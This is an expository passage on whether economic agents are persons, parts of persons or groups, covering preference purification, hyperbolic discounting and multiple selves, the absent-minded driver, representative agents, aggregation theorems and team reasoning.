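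Guala points out that commitment puts behaviour beyond the theory of choice only if no change in costs or benefits would alter that behaviour. If a large enough bribe would tempt a committed official, an economist can still model the official's choice. Economists can therefore still use the theory to predict behaviour, but this doesn't answer Sen's objection to using it as a measure of welfare.

Ross judges policy by the welfare of particular people, a standard he calls normative individualism. He argues that most people care mainly about this welfare, and that an economist who chose another standard would be imposing private values on everyone else. An economist can use this standard and still explain events in terms of units other than people, just as an epidemiologist can judge a vaccination campaign by the health of individuals while modelling how a disease spreads between towns.

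Judging and explaining are separate tasks, but separating them leaves Ross with a practical problem. If the preferences in the model belong to a household, satisfying them may make one of its members worse off, as critics of Becker's model of the family feared. Ross therefore needs a measure of human welfare that doesn't come from the agents in the theory, such as the material standard he falls back on when preferences change. Economists who treat people as the agents seem to avoid this problem, since they observe the choices of the same people they want to help, but they have difficulty because people choose inconsistently.

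### The rational agent inside the person

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. They gave other students the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for. The median price was $7.12. Both groups faced the same outcomes, going home with either the mug or the money. Being given the mug first doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the results don't show which figure is the mistake.

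Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure people's welfare despite such inconsistencies. It usually does this by working out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the approach, say they have replaced the imaginary "Econs" of older theory with real humans, but Infante and colleagues reply that it models humans as "faulty Econs".

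They test the idea on an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake does to the body and how pleasant it is to eat. But that knowledge may not determine how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is in front, and there is no hidden preference to recover. SuperReasoner could invent a ranking to be consistent, but an economist would learn very little about Joe from it.

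Some purifiers use a more mathematical method, which runs into trouble with a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. According to expected utility theory, a rational chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If nothing has a utility of zero, the two choices imply

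0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

0.10 × U($2,500,000) > 0.11 × U($500,000)

and these can't both be true. Cumulative prospect theory explains the choices by letting people weigh probabilities unevenly, so that the step from 99% to 100% counts for more than the step from 10% to 11%. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed estimating these weights and then replacing them with the true probabilities. A doctor could use the corrected preferences to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient.

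Infante and colleagues question whether these choices involve an error. The experimenters told people the probabilities, and anyone asked to repeat them would get them right. The choices suggest false beliefs only if people were calculating expected utility, and there is little reason to think they were.

Hausman answered that economists can sometimes identify a preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, replied that Joe's regret depends on context too. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been unable to afford it in the cafeteria, he might have regretted eating the fruit. Asking Joe which is his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is.

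Another defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how the person reasons. It therefore doesn't need a flawless reasoner inside Joe. But coherence would still have to single out one ranking, and three different rankings fitted the fruit choices equally well.

The criticism does not apply everywhere. When several companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake. But where a person's own judgements conflict, the criticism creates a dilemma for the view that persons are the agents. Joe himself is a person but does not choose consistently, and the consistent chooser inside him may not exist.

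Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could still tidy Joe's preferences to fit a model, as long as they don't claim to have discovered what he really wants. A labour economist does something similar when assigning a single home address to a worker who has two. Robert Sugden has separately proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without referring to preferences. Economists would then still try to serve people, including those whose choices are too inconsistent to make them agents.

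## The view that a person is several agents

Economists can split an inconsistent person into several agents, just as they split an inconsistent firm. Someone who sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six has no single ranking of getting up early and sleeping in. But the person's evening self may have one ranking and their morning self another, so each can be treated as an agent. This keeps the assumption that agents are consistent but drops the assumption that each human being is one agent.

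Treating a person as several agents also lets economists apply game theory to how people manage themselves. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, collected examples of this self-management, such as people putting the alarm clock across the room, or a pregnant woman asking her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she later demands it. Schelling noticed that people use the same tactics, such as making threats and removing options, on one another.

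### Why people abandon their plans

The formal theory begins with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years, who chooses the schedule that looks best today. If they are free to reconsider later, they will generally no longer want to follow that schedule, even though nothing unexpected has happened to their tastes or means.

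The reason is that people discount, or give a satisfaction less weight because it is in the future. Strotz uses the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. Someone might give it a certain weight because the date is a birthday, and that weight stays the same as the day approaches. Weight that depends on how far away the day is, however, changes as the months pass. This second kind of discounting changes the person's plans unless they discount at a constant rate, so that each extra day of delay reduces the weight of a satisfaction by the same proportion.

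Suppose that exercising tomorrow reduces a person's satisfaction by 6 units that day and raises it by 8 the day after, and that the person multiplies future satisfaction by a positive number k for each day of delay. Exercising is then worth −6k + 8k² today and −6 + 8k tomorrow. The first expression is k times the second, so they have the same sign, and the person never has a reason to change their mind.

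Someone who discounts in any other way can precommit, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The person can instead choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. He suggests that precommitment is not more common because people are unsure what they will want and will also give something up to keep their options open.

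Strotz concludes that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" and compares these individuals to a family of brothers. The oldest living brother divides the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies. Each new head of the family favours different brothers, so the family has no single set of preferences.

Strotz suggests that governments that want to respect people's preferences should trust plans that start a couple of years from now. Mr Smith can weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970 fairly well, because neither date is close enough to tempt him. Schelling's example of the birth is a difficult case for this rule because the woman made her plan months earlier, when she was not in pain. This made her calmer but may also have led her to misjudge the pain.

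### One person or two players

In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave economists a simple formula for this kind of conflict. If u₀ is today's satisfaction, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, today's utility is

U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The number δ is an ordinary constant discount factor, and β is an extra factor, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of everything after today equally. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights on the first four days are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Almost all the discounting happens between today and tomorrow. This roughly matches the hyperbolic curves that psychologists found in experiments on animals and people, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Laibson therefore calls the formula quasi-hyperbolic. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares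 about later ones.

If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, the exercise plan looks like this today:

0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = +1

Tomorrow, the cost is immediate and no longer discounted:

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

An economist who treats the person as one agent sees a preference reversal, since the person wanted to exercise and then, with no new information, no longer wanted to. If the economist instead treats each day's time slice of the person as a separate agent, there is no reversal, because today's slice consistently prefers that the exercise happens and tomorrow's slice consistently prefers that it doesn't.

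The two slices are then players in a game. Laibson looks for an equilibrium in which each slice does its best given what the later ones will actually do, which can be found by working backwards from the end. Tomorrow's slice will rest, because resting is worth 0 and exercising is worth −2. Today's slice can foresee this but can't prevent it, so the equilibrium is no exercise.

Today's slice would therefore benefit from changing the game. For example, it could give a friend a deposit that the friend keeps if tomorrow's slice doesn't exercise. If losing the deposit would reduce the satisfaction of tomorrow's slice by 3, resting is now worth −3, so tomorrow's slice exercises. Today's slice would give up anything less than 1 unit of satisfaction to arrange this, whereas someone who discounts at a constant rate would see no point in it.

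This assumes that people foresee their own behaviour. In George Akerlof's 1991 version of the theory, they don't. The person still doesn't exercise, but sees no need for a deposit and may make the same plan again the next day.

Laibson looked for signs of commitment in what people own. Houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to turn into cash protect a person's savings from their later selves. At the end of 1994, such assets made up more than two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets. This is weak evidence of a desire for commitment, because people also buy houses to live in and many pensions have tax advantages. The model also implies that making it easier to borrow against a house or pension can leave people worse off, because it removes a restraint they had reason to want.

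### Interests and brain systems

In Laibson's model, only one time slice is in control at any moment. The psychiatrist George Ainslie instead divides a person into interests, which are lasting tendencies to seek particular rewards. Throughout the week, someone may have an interest in drinking and another in staying sober, with the first usually winning on Friday night and the second on Monday morning. Ainslie's approach counts two agents in this person, where dividing the week into daily time slices would count seven.

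Ainslie's *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) describes a person's options as competing for reward in an internal marketplace. The currently dominant option has to head off rivals likely to dominate later, which produces "limited warfare" within the person. No part of the mind is in charge, and what people call the will is a bargaining situation that works because people treat their current choice as a precedent.

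The exercise example shows how a precedent can change a decision. On the day itself, exercising once is worth −2. But suppose the person could exercise every day and takes skipping today as a sign that they will skip every later session. Seen from today, each later session is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1. If three later sessions depend on today's, exercising today is worth −2 + 3 = +1, so the person exercises.

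The successive choices resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because each day's slice most wants to rest while later slices exercise. Ainslie's account also explains why self-control can become compulsive, because someone who treats every lapse as a precedent can't easily take a day off, even for a good reason. A critic could object that resting today is only evidence about tomorrow's choice and does not cause it. If tomorrow's choice will be the same regardless, today's slice still does better by resting.

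A third approach divides the person into parts of the brain that work at the same time. Davis (2010), in *Neuroeconomics*, borrows Ross's distinction between two kinds of research. In "behavioural economics in the scanner", researchers assume that the person is the agent and look for the mechanisms behind the person's choices. In "neurocellular economics", they use optimization and equilibrium to model neurons and circuits, without assuming anything about the whole person.

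Davis points out that anyone who starts with many agents in one head has to explain why they usually behave like one person. As Davis describes it, Ross's explanation is that the parts of a brain depend on the same body for survival, so evolution has favoured parts that coordinate. Other people add to this pressure because they need someone predictable to deal with.

### The brain-imaging dispute

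In 2004 Samuel McClure, Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for brain activity corresponding to β and δ. They scanned people who were choosing between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. The smaller voucher arrived the same day, in two weeks or in a month.

The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and some connected regions were more active when one of the vouchers was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays, and relatively more active when people chose the later voucher. The researchers concluded that two systems were involved, an impatient one that responds especially to immediate rewards and a patient one that evaluates rewards at any delay.

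But people usually value a voucher today more than the same voucher in a month. A region that tracked only how much someone valued the options would also be more active when one of them was immediate. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. The immediate option was always $20. The delayed option ranged from just over $20 to $110 and came after six hours to six months. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how steeply that person discounted, and calculated what each delayed offer was worth to them.

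Because the $20 never changed, differences between trials had to come from the delayed offer. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value the person placed on that offer, even when the money was months away. McClure and colleagues had assigned these regions to the impatient system. Kable and Glimcher concluded that the regions track value in general, so they saw no need for a separate system for immediate rewards.

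Later studies have mostly supported a single valuation system, although they do not rule out a separate process of self-control. In 2007, McClure's team repeated their experiment with thirsty people and squirts of juice or water, and again found more activity in the regions they had linked to impatience when a drink was available immediately. But in 2010, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these regions did not depend on whether an immediate payment was available.

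In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters choosing between foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each dieter valued a food, whether or not the dieter showed self-control. When dieters resisted tasty but unhealthy food, a region of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active and seemed to influence that valuation. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues tested the role of the lateral prefrontal cortex directly by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate money more often, but did not change how attractive they rated the rewards or how they chose between two delayed payments.

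A region that adjusts a valuation is more like a component of one chooser than a second chooser with its own preferences. The imaging evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that the brain contains two agents with different discount rates. The evidence doesn't refute Laibson's formula, which describes choices and could be correct whatever mechanism produces them.

### When splitting changes the answer

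A person's time slices disagree about exercise because they weigh the same outcomes differently. Splitting a person into several agents can also matter when the agents all want the same thing.

Selten introduced the agent normal form in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). It assigns a separate agent to each of a player's information sets, which are groups of decision points that the player can't tell apart. All of a player's agents receive that player's payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. Selten wanted to test whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes, and the split allows a player to make a mistake at one information set without making one at another.

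Treating a person as several agents usually causes no problems if the person never forgets anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that a suitable equilibrium among the agents then leads to the same results as the person's best plans. If the person does forget things, the results can differ.

Suppose someone hides a spare key on Monday, has forgotten where it is by Friday, and has time to search only one place. Hiding the key in the shed and looking there is worth 2. Hiding it under the doormat, where a burglar might find it, and looking there is worth 1. Looking in the wrong place is worth 0. A single agent would plan to use the shed both times. But if the person's Monday and Friday selves are separate agents, using the doormat both times is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to the shed unless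 the other does too.

Treating a person as several agents can also change what she should do when agents might make mistakes. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) gives an example in which a player can either make a choice herself later or pass it to someone with the same interests. If she is a single agent, she has no reason to pass it on, because she can keep the choice and then pick the better option. The agent normal form, however, treats her later self as a separate agent who might make a mistake. She should then pass the choice on if she is more certain of the other player's behaviour than of her own, for example if she thinks her later self will make a mistake 2% of the time and the other player only 1%.

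### The absent-minded driver

Selten's method assigns one agent to each information set, but it is unclear how to apply it when a person passes through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a driver who sits in a bar late at night, planning the journey home. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and missing both means a night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look identical, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first.

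The driver can't plan to take only the second exit, because the plan has to be the same at both. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. The driver can do better by leaving it to chance. If p is the probability of continuing at each exit, the expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

The driver reaches an exit. Over many such journeys, the driver would reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the probability that this exit is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. Whether the driver should still follow the plan depends on what would happen at the other exit if the driver changed the plan at this one.

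Suppose that the driver at the other exit would make the same change. If the new probability of continuing is q, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q)

The original plan, with q at 2/3, gives an expected payoff of 1.6. Reducing q to 1/3 gives 1.8, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. By this reasoning, the only plan the driver would not want to abandon is to exit with probability 5/9 and continue with probability 4/9. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* puts the value of that plan at about 1.19, which is less than the 1.33 the driver expected in the bar from the original plan.

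Now suppose that the driver treats the self at the other exit as a separate agent who will keep to the original plan whatever happens here. Exiting gives

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

and continuing gives

0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so the driver gains nothing by changing the plan. The driver's preferences and beliefs are the same in both calculations, which differ only in how the other self is treated.

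Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, favour the second calculation and say there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended this approach to games between several forgetful players.

Itzhak Gilboa went further and replaced the driver with two independent agents, letting chance decide which one acts first. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that this changes the problem. Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the one who continues acts first, both agents get home and receive 4. Otherwise they receive 0, so the average is 2. The forgetful driver cannot achieve this, because the driver must follow the same plan at both exits.

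Piccione and Rubinstein also ask why the driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as no evidence of what will happen at the other, where an identical person will face an identical situation. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, raise a similar doubt about dividing the driver into two agents. They reason instead about the possible destinations at each moment and conclude that a driver who sees an exit should continue with probability of about 0.53.

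The right calculation seems to depend on the kind of change the driver is considering. A slip of the hand on the wheel at one exit need not happen at the other, but a convincing argument for a new plan should be just as convincing at both. The assumption that the other self will not change is therefore harder to defend when the driver is reasoning than when making a mistake. But the copying assumption leads to a plan that the driver in the bar would reject. Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm view on how to resolve this, and argue that more than one analysis is reasonable.

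### Whether selves can explain anything

Splitting a person into several agents invites the same objection as splitting the ant that switched nests. An economist can always add another self to explain a choice after seeing it, and theorists have proved that a model with enough selves can fit any set of choices.

A model can have many selves and still have little freedom to fit different behavior. Laibson's formula gives someone about 22,000 daily selves between the ages of twenty and eighty, but they all share the same β, δ and utility function, so the model is easy to contradict. In the model, a person can plan to exercise tomorrow and then refuse, but can't reject the plan today and prefer it tomorrow if the costs and benefits stay the same. Delaying two payments by the same amount of time should also make people more willing to wait for the larger one.

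Kable and Glimcher tested that last prediction in a 2010 study. People were about as impatient when the earlier payment was weeks away as when it was immediate. This counts against the formula, at least for choices about money, and shows that a model with thousands of selves can fail a test. Ainslie's interests are harder to test because the theory doesn't limit how many a person can have, so an economist could invent one for each puzzling choice.

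Even a successful prediction may not show that a person is several agents. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer explained precommitment with a single agent who ranks menus as well as meals. This agent prefers a menu with only fruit to one with fruit and cake, because resisting the cake takes effort. Such a person would pay to have the cake removed, just as today's self would pay to restrain tomorrow's if the person were several agents. An economist therefore can't tell from the payment alone whether one self is restraining another or a single agent is avoiding temptation.

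## The view that households, firms and groups are agents

Economists who divide a person into several agents can also treat several people as one. They often have little choice, because most spending surveys record what a household bought and not which member wanted it. Groups also make decisions that bind even the members who object, as when a couple signs one mortgage or a parliament passes one budget. A model with one decision-maker is also simple and can still predict well, as the gravity model does when it treats each country as an agent.

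But a group qualifies as an agent only if its choices are consistent, and consistent members don't guarantee a consistent group.

### Samuelson's family

Economists had long drawn indifference curves for whole countries, as if a country were a single consumer. Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that such curves generally do not exist. He worried that he had proved too much, because most consumers live in families, and the same proof seemed to rule out indifference curves for families too. In a passage that Bergstrom (1995) quotes in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, Samuelson asked "Who after all is the consumer", and whether the consumer was a bachelor, a spinster or the "spending unit" of the statisticians.

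Samuelson argued that a family can act as one consumer if its members agree on how much each deserves. Formally, the family has a welfare function W(U₁, U₂, …) that rises with each member's utility, and it always divides its budget to make W as large as possible. If children's shoes become more expensive, the parents weigh the child's needs against their own again and may buy less wine. An economist who sees only the family's total purchases can't distinguish the family from a single rational consumer.

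To maximize such a function, the family has to keep adjusting how it divides its income as prices change. If it always gives one spouse 60% and the other 40%, it generally won't maximize one.

Gary Becker argued that a family can act as a single agent even if most of its members are selfish, as long as a generous parent controls enough of the money. He called this the rotten kid theorem. Suppose the parent always tops up a child's income until the child has a quarter of the family's total. If the child earned an extra £20 in a way that cost the parent £40, the family's total would fall by £20 and the child's share by £5, so even a selfish child would turn down the £20.

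Bergstrom shows that the theorem depends on family members being able to pass well-being to one another at a constant rate, as they can with money. In Becker's example, a husband who controls the budget and is generous to his wife reads in bed with a light that keeps her awake. An electrician offers to disable the light in secret. Becker thought she would refuse, because a less happy husband would give her less. But without the light, the husband may have to give up less of his own well-being for each gain in hers, and Bergstrom finds reasonable preferences for which accepting leaves her better off.

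### When one consumer can stand for many

Some economists treat a country's population as one imagined consumer, called a representative agent, whose decisions stand for everybody's. They do this even though nobody keeps redistributing the country's income to suit everyone, as a parent might in a household.

Suppose Ann spends 40p of each extra pound on food and Bob spends 20p. Moving £100 from Ann to Bob reduces their combined spending on food by £20, although prices and their total income haven't changed. A single consumer with that total income would have no reason to buy less food. William Gorman showed in 1953 that a representative consumer who responds only to prices and total income exists only if everyone would divide an extra pound among goods in the same way. Ann may still spend £50 more on food than Bob at every income, but the lines showing how their spending grows with income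 must be straight and parallel. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists".

A less demanding kind of representative only has to match the group's spending for a given distribution of income. Suppose that Ann always spends half her income on food, Bob always spends a quarter, and each has £100. Together they spend £75 of their £200 on food, as would a single consumer who always spent 37.5% on food. If Ann had £150 and Bob £50, their representative would have to spend 43.75% on food instead. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev build on a result from 1961 to show that such a representative exists whenever each person divides their spending among goods in the same proportions as their income grows. But an economist can't use one representative to predict the effects of a tax that redistributes income,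 because the tax changes which consumer represents the group.

### Groups that vote

Groups can also decide by voting. Even if three voters each have consistent preferences, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If A faces B first, A wins that vote and then loses to C, but starting with B against C makes A the final winner.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. His theorem concerns any procedure that turns every possible combination of members' rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking of three or more options. No such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

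- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

A group with a dictator can choose consistently despite the theorem, but then the dictator is the only agent the model needs. A group can also choose consistently if its members' preferences have a similar enough structure. For example, a board may be choosing how much to spend on advertising, with each director liking an amount less the further it is from their favourite. The median director's favourite then beats every alternative, and majority voting produces no cycles. The board can be a consistent agent on this question but still be inconsistent on others.

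### What survives in a market

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu examined whether people's combined behaviour in a market is more orderly because they all respond to the same prices. They added up individual excess demands, the differences between what people want at given prices and what they already own.

They found that total excess demand keeps three properties of an individual's excess demand. It doesn't jump as prices change. Its value at current prices is always zero, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price doesn't change it.

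Nothing else carries over in general. Kirman (1992) gives Debreu's version of the theorem in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* For any function with those three properties and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of people with textbook preferences and possessions whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum. The total can therefore violate the weak axiom even though no member does.

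Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, trace the problem to the effect of prices on incomes. When the price of wheat rises, people who sell wheat become richer and may eat more of it themselves. In one of their examples, two people own equal amounts of two goods. One puts a weight of 0.1 on the first good and 0.9 on the second, and the other does the reverse. A single textbook consumer would produce only one equilibrium price. These two people also produce one if their satisfaction from each good follows a logarithmic curve, but they produce three if it follows a certain quadratic curve.

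Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the result still holds even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. But the theorem shows only that some population could behave this badly, not that real ones do. Toda and Walsh point out that the theorem does not cover assumptions about how people's tastes relate to their possessions, or numerical limits on how their utility functions curve.

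Differences between people can even make total demand more regular. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if this isn't true of every individual. Kirman considers the assumption about incomes unrealistic, although Hildenbrand later gave a better argument for the same conclusion. A market, like an ant colony, may therefore be more regular than its members. But regular demand doesn't show that the market has preferences, because Becker's shoppers produced it by choosing at random.

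### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A representative consumer can buy exactly what the population buys and still have preferences opposite to everyone's. Kirman credits Michael Jerison with the first numerical example, in 1984.

Ann and Bob each spend £10 a month. At April prices, Ann's May purchases would have cost £8 and Bob's £11. At May prices, Ann's June purchases would have cost £11 and Bob's £8. In every other comparison, each person's purchases from another month would have cost more than £10.

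The representative spends £20 in April, when it could have bought the couple's May purchases for £19, so it prefers April's purchases to May's. By the same reasoning, it prefers May's to June's. If it is consistent, it must also prefer April's to June's. But the records show only that Ann prefers her April purchases to her May ones, and that Bob prefers his May purchases to his June ones. From best to worst, Ann may rank the months' purchases June, April, May, and Bob may rank them May, June, April. Both would then prefer June's purchases to April's, and a government that followed the representative's preferences would make both worse off.

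For this reason, *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative, which reproduces a population's demand, from a normative one, which also tracks its average welfare. A positive representative exists under much weaker conditions than Gorman's.

Kirman also objects that a representative may stop representing people when a policy changes. For example, regulators might make investors put up more of their own money when they borrow to buy shares. The rule would affect only some investors, so the representative that matched the market before would not match it afterwards.

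Tests of the representative agent are also hard to interpret. American consumption varied less than one theory of saving predicted for a single consumer, and economists took this as evidence against the theory. But Richard Clarida found similarly smooth consumption in a model where people all followed the theory and differed only in age. The error may therefore have been in assuming a single consumer, rather than in the theory. Kirman concludes that economists should abandon the representative agent.

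### Many households in place of one

Economists have only partly followed Kirman's advice. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) notes that researchers with only market-level data still commonly assume a representative consumer. In macroeconomics, however, models with many different households have become standard alongside models with a single household.

In a typical model of this kind, households face unpredictable changes in earnings and can neither insure fully against them nor borrow freely. Each household chooses how much to save, given its wealth, its current earnings and the interest rate. The economist adds up their savings and looks for an interest rate at which the total equals the amount firms want to use. The solution includes a distribution of wealth in which, at any time, some households are close to running out of money.

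Replacing one agent with many sometimes makes little difference. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found that average wealth was almost enough to predict how their model economy would develop. The households that held most of the wealth saved nearly the same fraction of an extra dollar, so Gorman's condition was almost true for the households that most affected the average.

But it can make a large difference to the explanation of a policy. In many models with one consumer, a cut in interest rates works mainly by encouraging that consumer to spend now instead of saving. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, much more of the effect comes from higher earnings, which households with little ready money quickly spend.

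This is good evidence against treating a whole economy as one agent for every purpose, but not against treating groups as agents, because the chooser in these models is usually a household. Samuelson's question about who the consumer is therefore still applies.

### A couple with different patience

A household that decides things jointly may have trouble keeping to its plans, even if each member would have no trouble alone. Suppose a couple shares everything and gives equal weight to each partner's satisfaction. One partner multiplies satisfaction by 0.9 for each year of delay, and the other by 0.5. They can have 10 units of satisfaction each now or 14 each next year. On average, the 14 units are worth

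14 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.8

so they take the 10 now. If they instead consider the same choice a year ahead, the earlier option is worth

10 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 7

and the later one is worth

14 × (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 7.42

so they plan to wait. When the year has passed, they face the first choice again and change their minds.

Neither partner does this alone, since the patient one would always wait and the impatient one never would. Their joint decision changes because the impatient partner cares little about anything two years away, so the patient partner's view counts for more.

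An economist who treated the couple as one person would find the same reversal that Laibson's formula produces, although neither partner shows it alone. In a larger group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, successive periods get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These weights follow a hyperbola like those psychologists have found in individuals.

Jackson and Yariv (2011; final version 2015) prove a general version in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. If a group's members share the same consumption but discount at different rates, and the group respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, its choices must be time-inconsistent. In the experiments reported in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv 2014), people chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of them made present-biased choices,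 and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can keep to its plans if its members' weights change over time. The theorem assumes that the group judges the future the same way at every date. If after a year the couple multiplies each partner's weight by that partner's discount factor, the weights go from 0.5 each to about 0.64 for the patient partner and 0.36 for the impatient one. Waiting is then worth about 10.6, more than 10, so they follow the plan.

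Millner and Heal describe a case in which giving the impatient partner less and less say seems reasonable rather than unfair. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at sixty. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha doesn't. A planner who gave them equal weight again at seventy would want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, while one who respected the original division would leave them alone. Whether the couple is a consistent agent therefore depends on whether its members can accept and keep to such an arrangement, which their discount rates alone don't determine.

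### Groups with views of their own

These results concern groups whose preferences come from adding up or voting on their members' preferences. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents because they do more than combine preferences. Such a group forms views about the world, acts on them to pursue its aims, and has procedures for keeping its views consistent.

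Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a drug only if it is both safe and profitable. The first thinks it is both. The second thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. The board votes two to one that the drug is safe and two to one that it is profitable, but it also votes two to one against the launch.

The board can't follow the majority on every question and stay consistent. It might vote only on safety and profit and then accept the conclusion that follows, which is to launch. The company then holds a position that two of its three directors reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't always be worked out from its members' attitudes one question at a time. They don't think this requires a mysterious group mind, because the group still acts only through its members.

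The company's consistency comes from a procedure that the directors chose and could change tomorrow. Someone who thinks that persons are the real agents could raise this as an objection, but it doesn't make the company less consistent. An outsider can predict the launch better by knowing the procedure and the votes on safety and profit than by asking each director whether to launch.

### Asking what we should do

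Theories of team reasoning start from how members think. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" and then does their part.

A game called Hi-Lo shows why this matters. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory can't explain why a perfectly rational player would. High is the best choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player's best choice depends on expectations in the same way. Both choosing Low is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

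Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject two natural ways to justify choosing High. A player might assume that the other is equally likely to choose either option, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5. But the other player could reason the same way and would then certainly choose High, so the assumption is false. Assuming that the players care about each other doesn't help either, because their payoffs are always equal and any weighted average of the two leaves the game unchanged.

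A team avoids this difficulty because it compares all four combinations of actions and finds that High and High is best, so each member chooses High. The Monday and Friday selves with the spare key were also playing Hi-Lo, and if they had reasoned as a team, they would have used the shed.

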